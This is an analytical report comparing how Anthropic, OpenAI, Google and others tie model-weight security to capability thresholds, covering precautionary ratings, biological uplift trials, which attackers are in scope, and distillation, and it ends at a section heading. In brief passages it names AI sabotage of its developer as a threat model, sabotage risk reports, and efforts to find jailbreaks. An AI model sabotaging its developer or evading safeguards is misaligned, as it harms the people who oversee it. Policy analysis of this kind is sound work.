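| Anthropic 3.4, novel chemical or biological weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Plan: at least ASL-3. Industry: roughly SL4 | No stage named |
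| Anthropic 3.4, misaligned AI | Sabotage with catastrophic consequences is plausible | No level | No stage named |
| Anthropic 3.4, automated research | Replace all research staff, or double the pace of progress | Plan: research on security. Industry: roughly SL4 | Delay to development or release only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | High controls | During development |
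| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | High controls | During development |
| OpenAI High, self-improvement | Equal to a mid-career engineer for every researcher | High controls | During development |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | New, highly dangerous threats, or full automation of making one | Critical standard, unspecified in version 2 | During development, which must halt until OpenAI specifies the standard |
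| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Unaided attacks on many hardened systems, or new attack strategies | As above | As above |
| OpenAI Critical, self-improvement | "Fully automated AI R&D" | As above | As above |
| Google critical, weapons | Help for low to medium resourced actors that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | SL2+ | For further development or release, once Google finds that a model has reached the level |
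| Google critical, cyber | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" for severe harm | SL2+ | As above |
| Google critical, manipulation | "Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts | SL2+ | As above |
| Google critical, research acceleration | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | SL3 | As above |
| Google critical, research automation | "Fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" | SL4, for the whole field | As above |
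| Google tracked, weapons or stealth | Significant but not severe harm | No numbered level | Google must judge security adequate for further development or release |

The companies come closest to agreement on models that help novices make weapons. Each measures that help against a baseline with less advanced AI: Anthropic's 2025 policy uses the online resources available in 2023, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. Their security standards are all meant at least partly to protect against non-state attackers, though OpenAI's is too vague to compare closely with the others.

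Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ more over AI research. Anthropic's top threshold is met if the pace of progress doubles, automation plausibly explains the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely. OpenAI's Critical threshold is met at five times the 2024 pace, or earlier if a superhuman research agent appears. If automation tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would probably consider its top threshold crossed and recommend roughly SL4 to the industry. Google would probably recommend SL3, and OpenAI might still require only its High controls.

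Neither version of Anthropic's framework has a cyber threshold, while OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both have one. A model whose only dangerous ability is hacking would therefore trigger a security requirement at OpenAI and Google but not at Anthropic.

### How binding the triggers are

Google has given itself the widest exceptions. A model that reaches a critical level may go ahead if its weights have the recommended security, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google says this could be justified if its existing protections match those on other models with similar capabilities or risks, or if the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the danger. It also says it may adjust the recommended levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

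There is a reasonable argument for this exception, because if a competitor guards an equally capable model badly, a thief can steal that one, and extra security at Google may achieve little. But Google would need to know how well its competitors guard their weights, which companies rarely disclose in detail. The argument also holds only if a second poorly guarded model adds little risk, although it gives thieves another chance. If every developer adopted the same exception, each could cite the others' weak security and none would have to reach the recommended level. Google does not commit to telling the public when it uses the exception.

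OpenAI's marginal-risk clause has tighter conditions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released or built a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, whereas Google only has to match other developers. It is unclear whether the clause covers protection against theft, because OpenAI sometimes treats safeguards and security controls as separate and sometimes uses "safeguards" for both.

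The Critical rule requires development to halt, which looks stricter than any of these requirements. Read literally, the rule lets development resume once OpenAI itself has specified a sufficient standard. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so specifying a standard should not be enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the advice of its internal safety group, but the board can reverse that decision.

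A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also contained an exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This exception was narrower than Google's because it required a serious danger from another developer and did not let Anthropic decide more generally that lower security was adequate.

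Anthropic commits to less in version 3.4, so it needs fewer exceptions. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning, with some redactions. These rules make the decision more visible than Google's would be, but they do not set a minimum level of security.

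### Other developers

The remaining large developers were less specific in their 2025 frameworks, which METR compared that December. Meta said it would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and would limit access to a core research team and protect the model against theft. It would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable such an attack if it could not reduce the risk. Even for a model at that level, Meta promised protection against theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

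Microsoft applied baseline security to any model that showed early signs of a dangerous ability, and promised stronger measures as the model's rating rose to high or critical. Amazon tied its security measures to critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and said it would deploy a model that crossed one only with appropriate safeguards.

xAI did not raise its security requirement with capability. It set a single standard, which was to prevent a motivated attacker who is not a state from stealing critical information about its models. Nvidia, which releases many of its models openly, said it would at first restrict the weights of a model with frontier capabilities to essential staff. That restriction applies before release, so it offers no protection once Nvidia publishes the weights.

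## Raising security when a threshold cannot be ruled out

The triggers in these frameworks are easy to apply only when a developer can tell whether a model has reached a threshold, and often it can't. A model may do well on some tests and badly on others, and nobody is sure how closely the tests resemble the work of building a weapon. The developer still has to decide how well to guard the weights. Precautionary activation means applying the higher security standard when the developer has not found that the model has crossed the threshold but cannot rule it out.

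### The burden of proof in Anthropic's 2025 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", apply the ASL-3 protections, and test the model again to confirm that it did not need ASL-4.

To show that a model was below a threshold, Anthropic had to do four things:

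- Make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways of misusing the model.
- Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and explain why the tests came out as they did.
- Try to get the most out of the model, using versions without refusal training and the tools and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker would have.
- Forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

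Anthropic allowed for theft when deciding how far below a threshold a model had to be, because someone could steal the weights in the months after testing and improve the model until it crossed the threshold. It acknowledged that this is very difficult to estimate. Its first policy had set a fixed sixfold buffer in scaling, but Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its methods.

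In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic predicted that there might be a substantial period in which it could not rule out the risk, even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. That version took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic was in that position before the end of the month.

### The Claude Opus 4 decision

The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown warning signs. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the model performed better in every area of concern and gave people some help in trials that used substitutes for weapons work. Because the early results were complicated, Anthropic's testers went through several rounds of feedback with the internal team that criticises their findings. Anthropic concluded that the model could stay at ASL-2, its baseline standard, but saw a "substantial probability" that the next model would need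 ASL-3.

After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it might need them, and it wanted to start early because it expected to have to refine them.

The next model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested versions from different stages of training. Some were better at biology and others at hacking, so, to be cautious, Anthropic gave its decision-makers a report with every version's scores.

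In the most direct test, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%.

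Anthropic divided each group's score by the internet-only group's score to measure uplift, the help that the model added. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and an uplift of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which was below the acceptable limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the threshold. If the internet-only group had scored 22%, the uplift would have been 2.86. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way on both scores, so the trial could not rule out an internet-only score of 22%.

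No model could have reached the upper mark, which was meant to indicate significant additional risk. The mark was five times the internet-only score of 25%, and *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, points out that this comes to 125%, a score that nobody can get. It quotes a reply conceding that the measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". The trial could still provide evidence that a model was below the threshold.

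The other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%; reached above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | As above | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | More than 80%, which Anthropic gives as 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
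| Designing viral DNA that evades screening | A complete working design for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four tests of laboratory research skills | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to human level |

The most concerning results came from the virology tasks, in which an AI agent had to complete many linked steps towards obtaining a virus. Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one of them. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. But Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessors on the weapons questions. It also made critical errors that would have caused many attackers to fail, and every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical error.

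Anthropic was unsure how well any of this applied outside the tests. It called written planning a much weaker stand-in for a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. The experts it consulted disagreed about how much of a barrier that skill is. Ho and Berg (2025) responded to the Opus 4 decision with *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, which examines whether such tests measure what amateurs could really do.

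Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, made the final decision to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic had not found that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not clearly rule it out. It did rule out the need for ASL-4. Opus 4 did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on short computational biology tasks, and specialists thought it unlikely to give experts substantial help with new weapons.

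Anthropic's decision to keep Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 is harder to reconcile with the rule. The model scored above 50% on both virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's own criteria required more evaluation. Anthropic answered that Sonnet 4 remained below the 80% mark, but that is a weaker claim than having ruled out the threshold. The rest of the evidence was more reassuring. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 was close to the 1.53 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already cleared, and Deloitte found that the two models performed similarly. However, the planning trial used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. Keeping the model at ASL-2 seems reasonable, but it depended on Anthropic's judgement about which tests to trust.

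When Anthropic announced its Opus 4 decision, it said it might "remove or adjust" the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. This condition is looser than the policy's, which required a model at ASL-2 to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Later models made the option to relax the protections less important, and Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

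### OpenAI's ratings and Google's alerts

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became OpenAI's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI chose that rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

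The ChatGPT agent rating meant that OpenAI had to protect the model's weights with its High security controls. The later cybersecurity rating added little to weight security, because those controls are the same in every area and OpenAI was already treating its recent models as High in biology. It mainly affected safeguards against misuse. OpenAI presented both ratings as precautionary choices, whereas Anthropic's policy at the time required the higher standard once the company could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold.

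Google's alert thresholds give it a warning while there may still be time to prepare, which Anthropic's rule did not provide by itself. But if the assessment after an alert is inconclusive, Google could keep the model at its existing security level, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required ASL-3.

### When precaution is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows when a developer should raise security without being sure. It should do so when

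p × r × H > C

Here p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and r is the reduction in the chance of theft. H is the expected harm if someone steals a model that has crossed the threshold, counting thefts that never lead to an attack. C is the cost of the extra security, including slower research.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model has crossed the threshold (all the numbers here are invented). Better security would cut the chance of theft over the next year by three percentage points, from 5% to 2%, and would cost $200 million. If the model has crossed the threshold, the expected harm from a theft is $50 billion. The expected benefit of better security is therefore 0.3 × 0.03 × $50 billion, or $450 million, which exceeds the cost, so the developer should raise security.

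By the same formula, the extra security is worth buying when p is at least C / (r × H), which here is $200 million divided by $1.5 billion, or about 13%. A developer that was 80% sure its model was below the threshold should therefore still apply the higher standard. The best argument for a rule like Anthropic's is that waiting until the model had more likely than not crossed the threshold would leave the weights too weakly protected whenever the chance was between 13% and 50%.

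The answer depends heavily on the size of the harm, which is the number developers know least about. If the expected harm from a theft were $5 billion, the benefit would be only $45 million, and the extra security would not be worth $200 million even if the model had certainly crossed the threshold. The formula also leaves out harm from the theft of a model that has not crossed. If thieves could do damage with such a model, or improve it until it crossed, the case for security would be stronger.

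If a developer waits for better evidence before raising security, it risks a theft it cannot reverse. Someone could steal the weights during testing, and a later finding that the model was dangerous would not help the developer get them back. A developer that raises security early can still remove any measures that turn out to be unnecessary. The prospect of better evidence is therefore a weaker reason for delay here than it normally is for an expensive decision.

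Suppose that conclusive test results will arrive in three months and that the risk of theft is spread evenly over the year. Raising security now protects the weights for the whole year, while waiting for the results protects them for nine months at most but may show that the extra security is unnecessary. Which option is better depends on whether the developer can stop paying for the extra security once the results arrive.

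| How the $200 million is spent | Net benefit of acting now | Net benefit of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the year, stopping if the model turns out to be below the threshold | $355 million | $292.5 million |
| All at the start, with nothing recoverable | $250 million | $277.5 million |

In the first row, acting now costs $50 million for the first three months, with a 30% chance of paying the remaining $150 million. The expected cost is therefore $95 million, against a benefit of $450 million. Waiting has an expected cost of $45 million, but the benefit falls to $337.5 million because the weights are exposed for a quarter of the year.

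In the second row, waiting is slightly better because a 70% chance of avoiding the whole $200 million expense is worth a little more than three months of protection. Theft is permanent, which favours acting early, but waiting can still be better when the security is a large expense that the developer cannot recover.

In 2025, Anthropic was probably closer to the first row. Much of the cost of ASL-3 must have gone into building systems, and Anthropic could not have recovered that money. But it expected its later models to need the same systems soon, so it was mostly spending the money a few months early. The argument is weaker for a developer that would have to build protections it might not need for years.

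### Doubts about the AI research thresholds

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic originally ruled out its AI research thresholds if a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours, since such a model clearly could not replace a researcher. Once models could do these tasks, Anthropic had to test directly for AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold.

Anthropic determined that neither Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, nor Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had crossed this threshold. But it wrote in February that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming more difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did not make a precautionary finding like the one it had made for Opus 4. Instead, on 10 February it published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, having promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to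 write one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one.

Anthropic did most of what a precautionary finding would have required. Both models already had the required ASL-3 security, and the sabotage reports addressed much of what would have gone into the required written case about models pursuing harmful goals. The reports also gave readers an argument to examine, which is more useful than only stating that the model was below the threshold.

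The reasonable objection is that the rule existed for this kind of doubt. Anthropic had promised strong evidence that a model lacked the necessary skills. The policy suggested treating the threshold as crossed if the decision increasingly depended on subjective judgement, but Anthropic chose its own substitute. This was adequate because the required security happened to be in place already. It would not have been adequate at the next research threshold, which required at least ASL-4 security.

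Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no rule that a threshold counts as crossed when crossing it cannot be ruled out. One of the two ways a model can reach the policy's automated research threshold is by replacing the whole research staff. That is a much higher bar than replacing one entry-level employee, so it is easier to say that a model falls short of it.

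Anthropic reached this conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It found that the model remained well below its human engineers, and reported that METR's tests were consistent with that conclusion. Anthropic still finds this threshold hard to define. It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July, and it suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding protections, might be sensible. Such thresholds would bring its policy closer to Google's alerts.

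### Mythos 5 and the reworded weapons threshold

Anthropic's 2026 thresholds cover known (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical and biological weapons. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

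Anthropic had changed the wording of CB-2 on 26 May, about two weeks before it published this judgement. The earlier description focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents. Under the new wording, the model must be able to functionally substitute for the scarce experts such a team would otherwise need to recruit. ConductAtlas records that Anthropic described the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision. In its list of changes, Anthropic wrote that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

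There is a good case for the new wording. Almost any capable model assists an expert team to some degree, and the old description, at least as ConductAtlas summarises it, gave little guidance on how much assistance was too much. If a shortage of leading specialists prevents new weapons, a threshold should depend on whether a model removes that shortage. In the new definition, Anthropic also specifies the comparison, which is what the team could do with access only to the best AI models of 2023, and gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities.

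But the new wording also seems narrower. A model could save an expert team months of work, or help it past several obstacles, without replacing the specialist the team lacks. This would count as assistance under the old description but might not count as substitution under the new one. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced actors sounds much like the old description, which makes it hard to regard the rewording as only a clarification. The model still might not have met the old threshold, which also concerned novel weapons, because its help might mostly concern known ones.

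The timing makes this worse, because Anthropic was presumably already testing Mythos 5, or about to, when it changed the definition. Nothing here shows that it changed the wording to get a particular result, but a threshold is more credible if the developer fixes it before seeing how the next model performs. Anthropic could have addressed the concern by publishing its judgement of Mythos 5 under both wordings.

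The 2025 rule would probably have led to a different outcome. It required strong evidence that a model lacked the relevant skills, and "a much less clear judgment" does not sound like strong evidence. If Anthropic had failed to rule out that policy's equivalent threshold, it would have had to treat Mythos 5 as having crossed it. Anthropic expected that threshold to require ASL-4 security.

Under the 2026 policy, even if Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, it would not have had to protect the model's weights better, because its own commitment at that level is still only ASL-3 or better. But it would have had to acknowledge that it held a model of a kind it thought developers generally needed roughly SL4 to protect.

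The calculation suggests more caution at CB-2, which concerns weapons on the scale of COVID-19, than at the lower threshold. Suppose that the expected harm from a theft is $1 trillion if the model has crossed the threshold, and that the stronger security costs $2 billion and again reduces the chance of theft by three percentage points. The security would then prevent $30 billion of expected harm if the model has crossed the threshold, so it is justified if the probability of that is at least $2 billion divided by $30 billion, or about 7%. These numbers are also invented, and the expected harm would be much lower if only one thief in a hundred would attempt such an attack. Still, a developer facing harm on this scale would need to be very confident in a finding that the model was below the threshold before relying on it.

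In September 2026, Anthropic again concluded that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, was below CB-2, though "with some uncertainty". It released the related model Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

### Objections to routine precaution

Besides costing money, applying the higher security standard to every strong model as a precaution gives a developer less reason to finish the tests that would show which models need it. Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 when it released the model. By September 2026 it stated directly that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. The security standard did not change in between, so outsiders could not tell from the standard alone when a model had crossed the threshold.

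A government deciding whether to regulate needs to know whether AI systems can already help novices make weapons or whether a developer is only being careful, and a rating of "ASL-3" or "High" can mean either. Researchers also need to know which models actually crossed a threshold to find out whether the tests work. If a developer often applies precautionary ratings and nothing bad happens, people may start to treat the ratings as a formality, even though the added security may have prevented harm.

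These are good reasons to publish more information, but weak reasons to leave the weights less protected while tests continue. A developer could raise its security and publish its estimate of the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The estimate would be rough, but readers could tell a 15% chance from a 90% chance. They could also check later whether the developer's estimates had been too high or too low.

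A more serious concern is that developers may take precautions only when the required security is within easy reach. Anthropic applied the precautionary rule to Opus 4 after months of preparing for ASL-3. It did not apply a similar rule to Mythos 5, when the corresponding security would have been roughly SL4, which is much harder to reach. The evidence about the two models also differed, so the comparison does not prove that this difficulty was the reason. OpenAI faced a similar problem in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. A precautionary rule is easiest to keep when the developer has already built the next level of security, so work on that level has to start well before test results become ambiguous.

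## Which outside attackers the standards cover

Anthropic has published a list of the attackers its ASL-3 security standard should stop and those it leaves out. The list comes from the 2025 policy, but it remains the best guide to what the company has committed to, because Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Google has described the attackers it aims to stop only in broad terms, and OpenAI has hardly described them at all.

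### The ASL-3 list

Anthropic put these groups in scope, which means that ASL-3 should keep the weights highly protected against them:

- hacktivists, who hack for a political cause
- criminal hacker groups
- organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- Anthropic's own employees, with large exceptions
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

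It put two kinds of outside attacker out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new attack chains or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attack chains using zero-day flaws

An attack chain is a series of steps that each give the attacker more access. A zero-day flaw is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The list covers a state that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but not a state that spends months planning a break-in at Anthropic.

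Anthropic left these attackers out on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". The exclusion therefore depends on a test result. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 before it released Claude Opus 4. If a later model had failed that test, the 2025 policy would have required stronger security, which Anthropic expected to cover state attackers.

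In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised "some defense against state-level attackers" without specifying which attacks it meant. In October 2024, it clarified which attackers were in and out of scope. Its May 2025 account of how it implemented ASL-3 was less precise, excluding nation-state attackers and any actor at the level of an "advanced persistent threat", a security term for a skilled group that stays hidden in a network for a long time. That term could describe more than ten non-state groups. The same document also includes the policy's more precise wording in full.

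### The list on RAND's scale

For outside attackers, ASL-3 roughly matches RAND's SL3. Cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams fall into RAND's class OC3, which SL3 should stop. An intelligence agency on an ordinary operation falls into OC4, which ASL-3 does not cover.

The ten or so non-state groups are harder to match to a RAND category. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a 60–80% chance of finding and using an unknown ("zero-day") flaw against a company with only basic security, so this skill alone would not narrow the field to ten groups. Anthropic excludes a group only if it also has state-level resources or backing, which would place the group at about OC4. An ordinary crime syndicate with a zero-day flaw is still in scope. ASL-3 is therefore a demanding promise, because it has to hold even when the attacker knows of a flaw that Anthropic doesn't.

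Google's SL2+ is RAND's SL2 with some added protection against well-resourced non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, says the added measures include proactive searches for intruders and a response team available at all hours. SL2+ therefore covers some of the same outsiders as ASL-3, but Google has not said that SL2+ should stop most of them.

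OpenAI's High controls are even harder to compare, because OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers they should stop. Its May 2026 governance framework lists encryption of the weights, approval by more than one person, limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models, and restrictions on data leaving the systems that run them. Some of these resemble RAND's SL3 measures, which suggests that OpenAI has organised criminals in mind. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asked OpenAI, among other things, to discuss which attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not, as Anthropic does. OpenAI could do this in its next framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it is writing that framework because models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

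| Outside attacker | Nearest RAND class | Anthropic, ASL-3 | Google, SL2+ | OpenAI, High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacker working alone | OC2 | In scope | In scope | Not stated |
| Cybercrime group or corporate espionage team | OC3 | In scope | Some added measures | Not stated |
| State campaign aimed at many targets at once | None | In scope | Probably, through SL2 | Not stated |
| Non-state group with state-level resources | OC4 | Out of scope | Unclear | Not stated |
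| State that targets the developer | OC4 or OC5 | Out of scope | Beyond what SL2+ aims at | Not stated |

### The case for leaving states out

At CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, Anthropic worried that a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. A state with a weapons programme already has trained scientists, laboratories and money, so it gains little from a model that can guide a science graduate through a known process. If the state steals the weights and does not share them, the number of groups able to make a weapon hardly changes.

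Anthropic made a related argument in May 2025, when it narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders. The disasters it was concerned about at CBRN-3 involve many people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to such widespread use.

The difficulty of stopping states also matters. Security against targeted state operations means roughly SL4, and Anthropic was only just reaching ASL-3 in May 2025. Its policy at the time did not allow it to keep a model without the required security, so requiring SL4 at CBRN-3 would probably have prevented the release of Opus 4. That would have been hard to justify, because states would gain little from the model.

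This is a good argument about what a state's own weapons scientists would gain from the model, but it is less convincing about the theft's other possible consequences.

### If a state passes the weights on or loses them

A state that steals a model might give it to an allied armed group, or someone might steal it from the state. Either way, people with basic training could end up with a copy without safeguards, which is the danger that CBRN-3 describes. Something similar happened in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had apparently come from the US National Security Agency. The criminals behind the WannaCry attack were using one of them within weeks.

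How much this matters depends on the chance that a stolen copy spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals or terrorists have a 1% chance of stealing the weights directly in a given year, that a state has a 20% chance, and that a copy stolen by a state has a 5% chance of reaching criminals or terrorists. The route through the state then adds 0.2 × 0.05, or another 1%, so a standard like ASL-3 that doesn't cover states leaves out half the risk. That share grows as ASL-3 security against criminals improves. If it cuts the chance of direct theft to 0.5%, the state route makes up two-thirds of the remaining risk.

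The chance of onward spread could be much lower than 5%. A state has good reasons to guard a stolen model, since a leak would help its rivals, might expose the operation and could give its enemies a weapon. If the chance were 0.5%, the state route would add only 0.1%, and leaving states out would make little difference. Nobody has a reliable figure, and Anthropic has not published an estimate. Anthropic's comparison with jailbreaks also becomes less reassuring as jailbreaks become harder to find, because theft then accounts for more of the ways an unguarded model could reach many people.

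### Other abilities in the same weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities. A model that can help novices make weapons can also write software, find security flaws and assist with research, and a state may want all three of those abilities.

The attackers that ASL-3 covers depend on the capability threshold that triggered it, and Anthropic's 2025 policy had no cyber threshold. The standard therefore did not account for a state stealing a model to attack other countries' power grids. Google does have a cyber threshold and accepts that states might want a model that reaches it, so it can't justify only SL2+ security for such a model by arguing that states would gain little from it.

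Anthropic could fairly reply that its policy deals with catastrophes, and that a state that steals a model to help its own software industry catch up harms Anthropic without causing one. A company may reasonably spend less on preventing ordinary espionage than on preventing mass deaths. But this reply doesn't apply to a state that uses the model for large-scale sabotage.

The argument for leaving states out is also harder to apply to recent models. Anthropic excluded them in 2025 because it expected that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The same expectation seems hard to justify for Mythos 5, because Anthropic has said the model could significantly help well-resourced actors, even if it is below the threshold for novel weapons.

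Anthropic does prepare for states that might try to get past its safeguards as users. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. It wrote that this could help it stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors with large teams" trying to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This preparation makes sense if future models will be useful to states, but in that case states could also be expected to try to steal the weights.

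### Novel weapons and automated research

At Anthropic's higher thresholds, well-resourced attackers benefit most. A model at the novel weapons threshold could replace the scarce specialist that a well-funded team lacks, and a state programme could easily be such a team. For this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. It thinks this would probably require security of about SL4.

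The case for covering states is even stronger for automated research. Anthropic's threshold covers fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, though Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. A state would gain more than almost anyone else from a model that reached this threshold, because it has the computing power and staff to use it, so Anthropic's recommendation covers groups backed by leading states.

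The older policy was less consistent, because its entry-level researcher threshold, AI R&D-4, required only ASL-3 security, which left targeted state attacks out of scope. Anthropic later explained that its concern at that threshold was mostly a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not depend on theft. That may be right, but a state could still gain a lot from stealing the model.

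In version 3.4, the recommended security level at both thresholds depends on which attackers remain outside a credible system of safety rules. At the research threshold, Anthropic adds that those inside such a system would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. The reasoning seems to be that a state bound by the same rules would handle a stolen model as carefully as its developer had to. In principle, an international agreement could therefore lower the security a developer needs. Without one, a developer has no good reason to leave the leading states off its list of attackers.

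Anthropic may be moving beyond ASL-3 in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced a delay to the company's next round of training. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the delay will last at least six weeks, partly so that Anthropic can improve its protection of weights, and could be extended if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Better protection would close the gap described here only if it defended against states that target the company.

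### Copying a model without stealing it

Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, through a technique called distillation. They send the model many questions, record the answers, and train their own model to respond in the same way. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so controls on access to them don't prevent distillation.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was just under 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily reach, so a single account might not have looked suspicious.

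These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the three companies' models improved. The figures are still good evidence that a weight-security standard leaves open a route that well-funded companies consider worth using.

Anthropic's ASL-2 security standard originally included a commitment to protect against distillation and "scaled attacks". Anthropic removed the commitment in October 2024, explaining that models under ASL-2 had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds, though distillation remained a concern for more capable models. By that reasoning, the commitment should have returned at ASL-3. But the 2025 ASL-3 security standard concerns the theft of weights, and none of its criteria mentions distillation. Anthropic's 2023 outline of ASL-3 had at least called for limiting the number of queries from each set of login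 credentials.

Distillation is a poor substitute for theft if the attacker wants help with weapons. The classifiers should block most of the relevant answers, so the copied model has little to learn from, whereas someone with the weights can run the model without classifiers. Distillation works much better for coding and general research skills, because the developer sells those and has to let customers see the answers. A state that mainly wants its companies to catch up in software may therefore have little need to steal the weights, unless it also wants the blocked material or a model that the developer has not released.

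## Employees, cloud providers and the dispute over insiders

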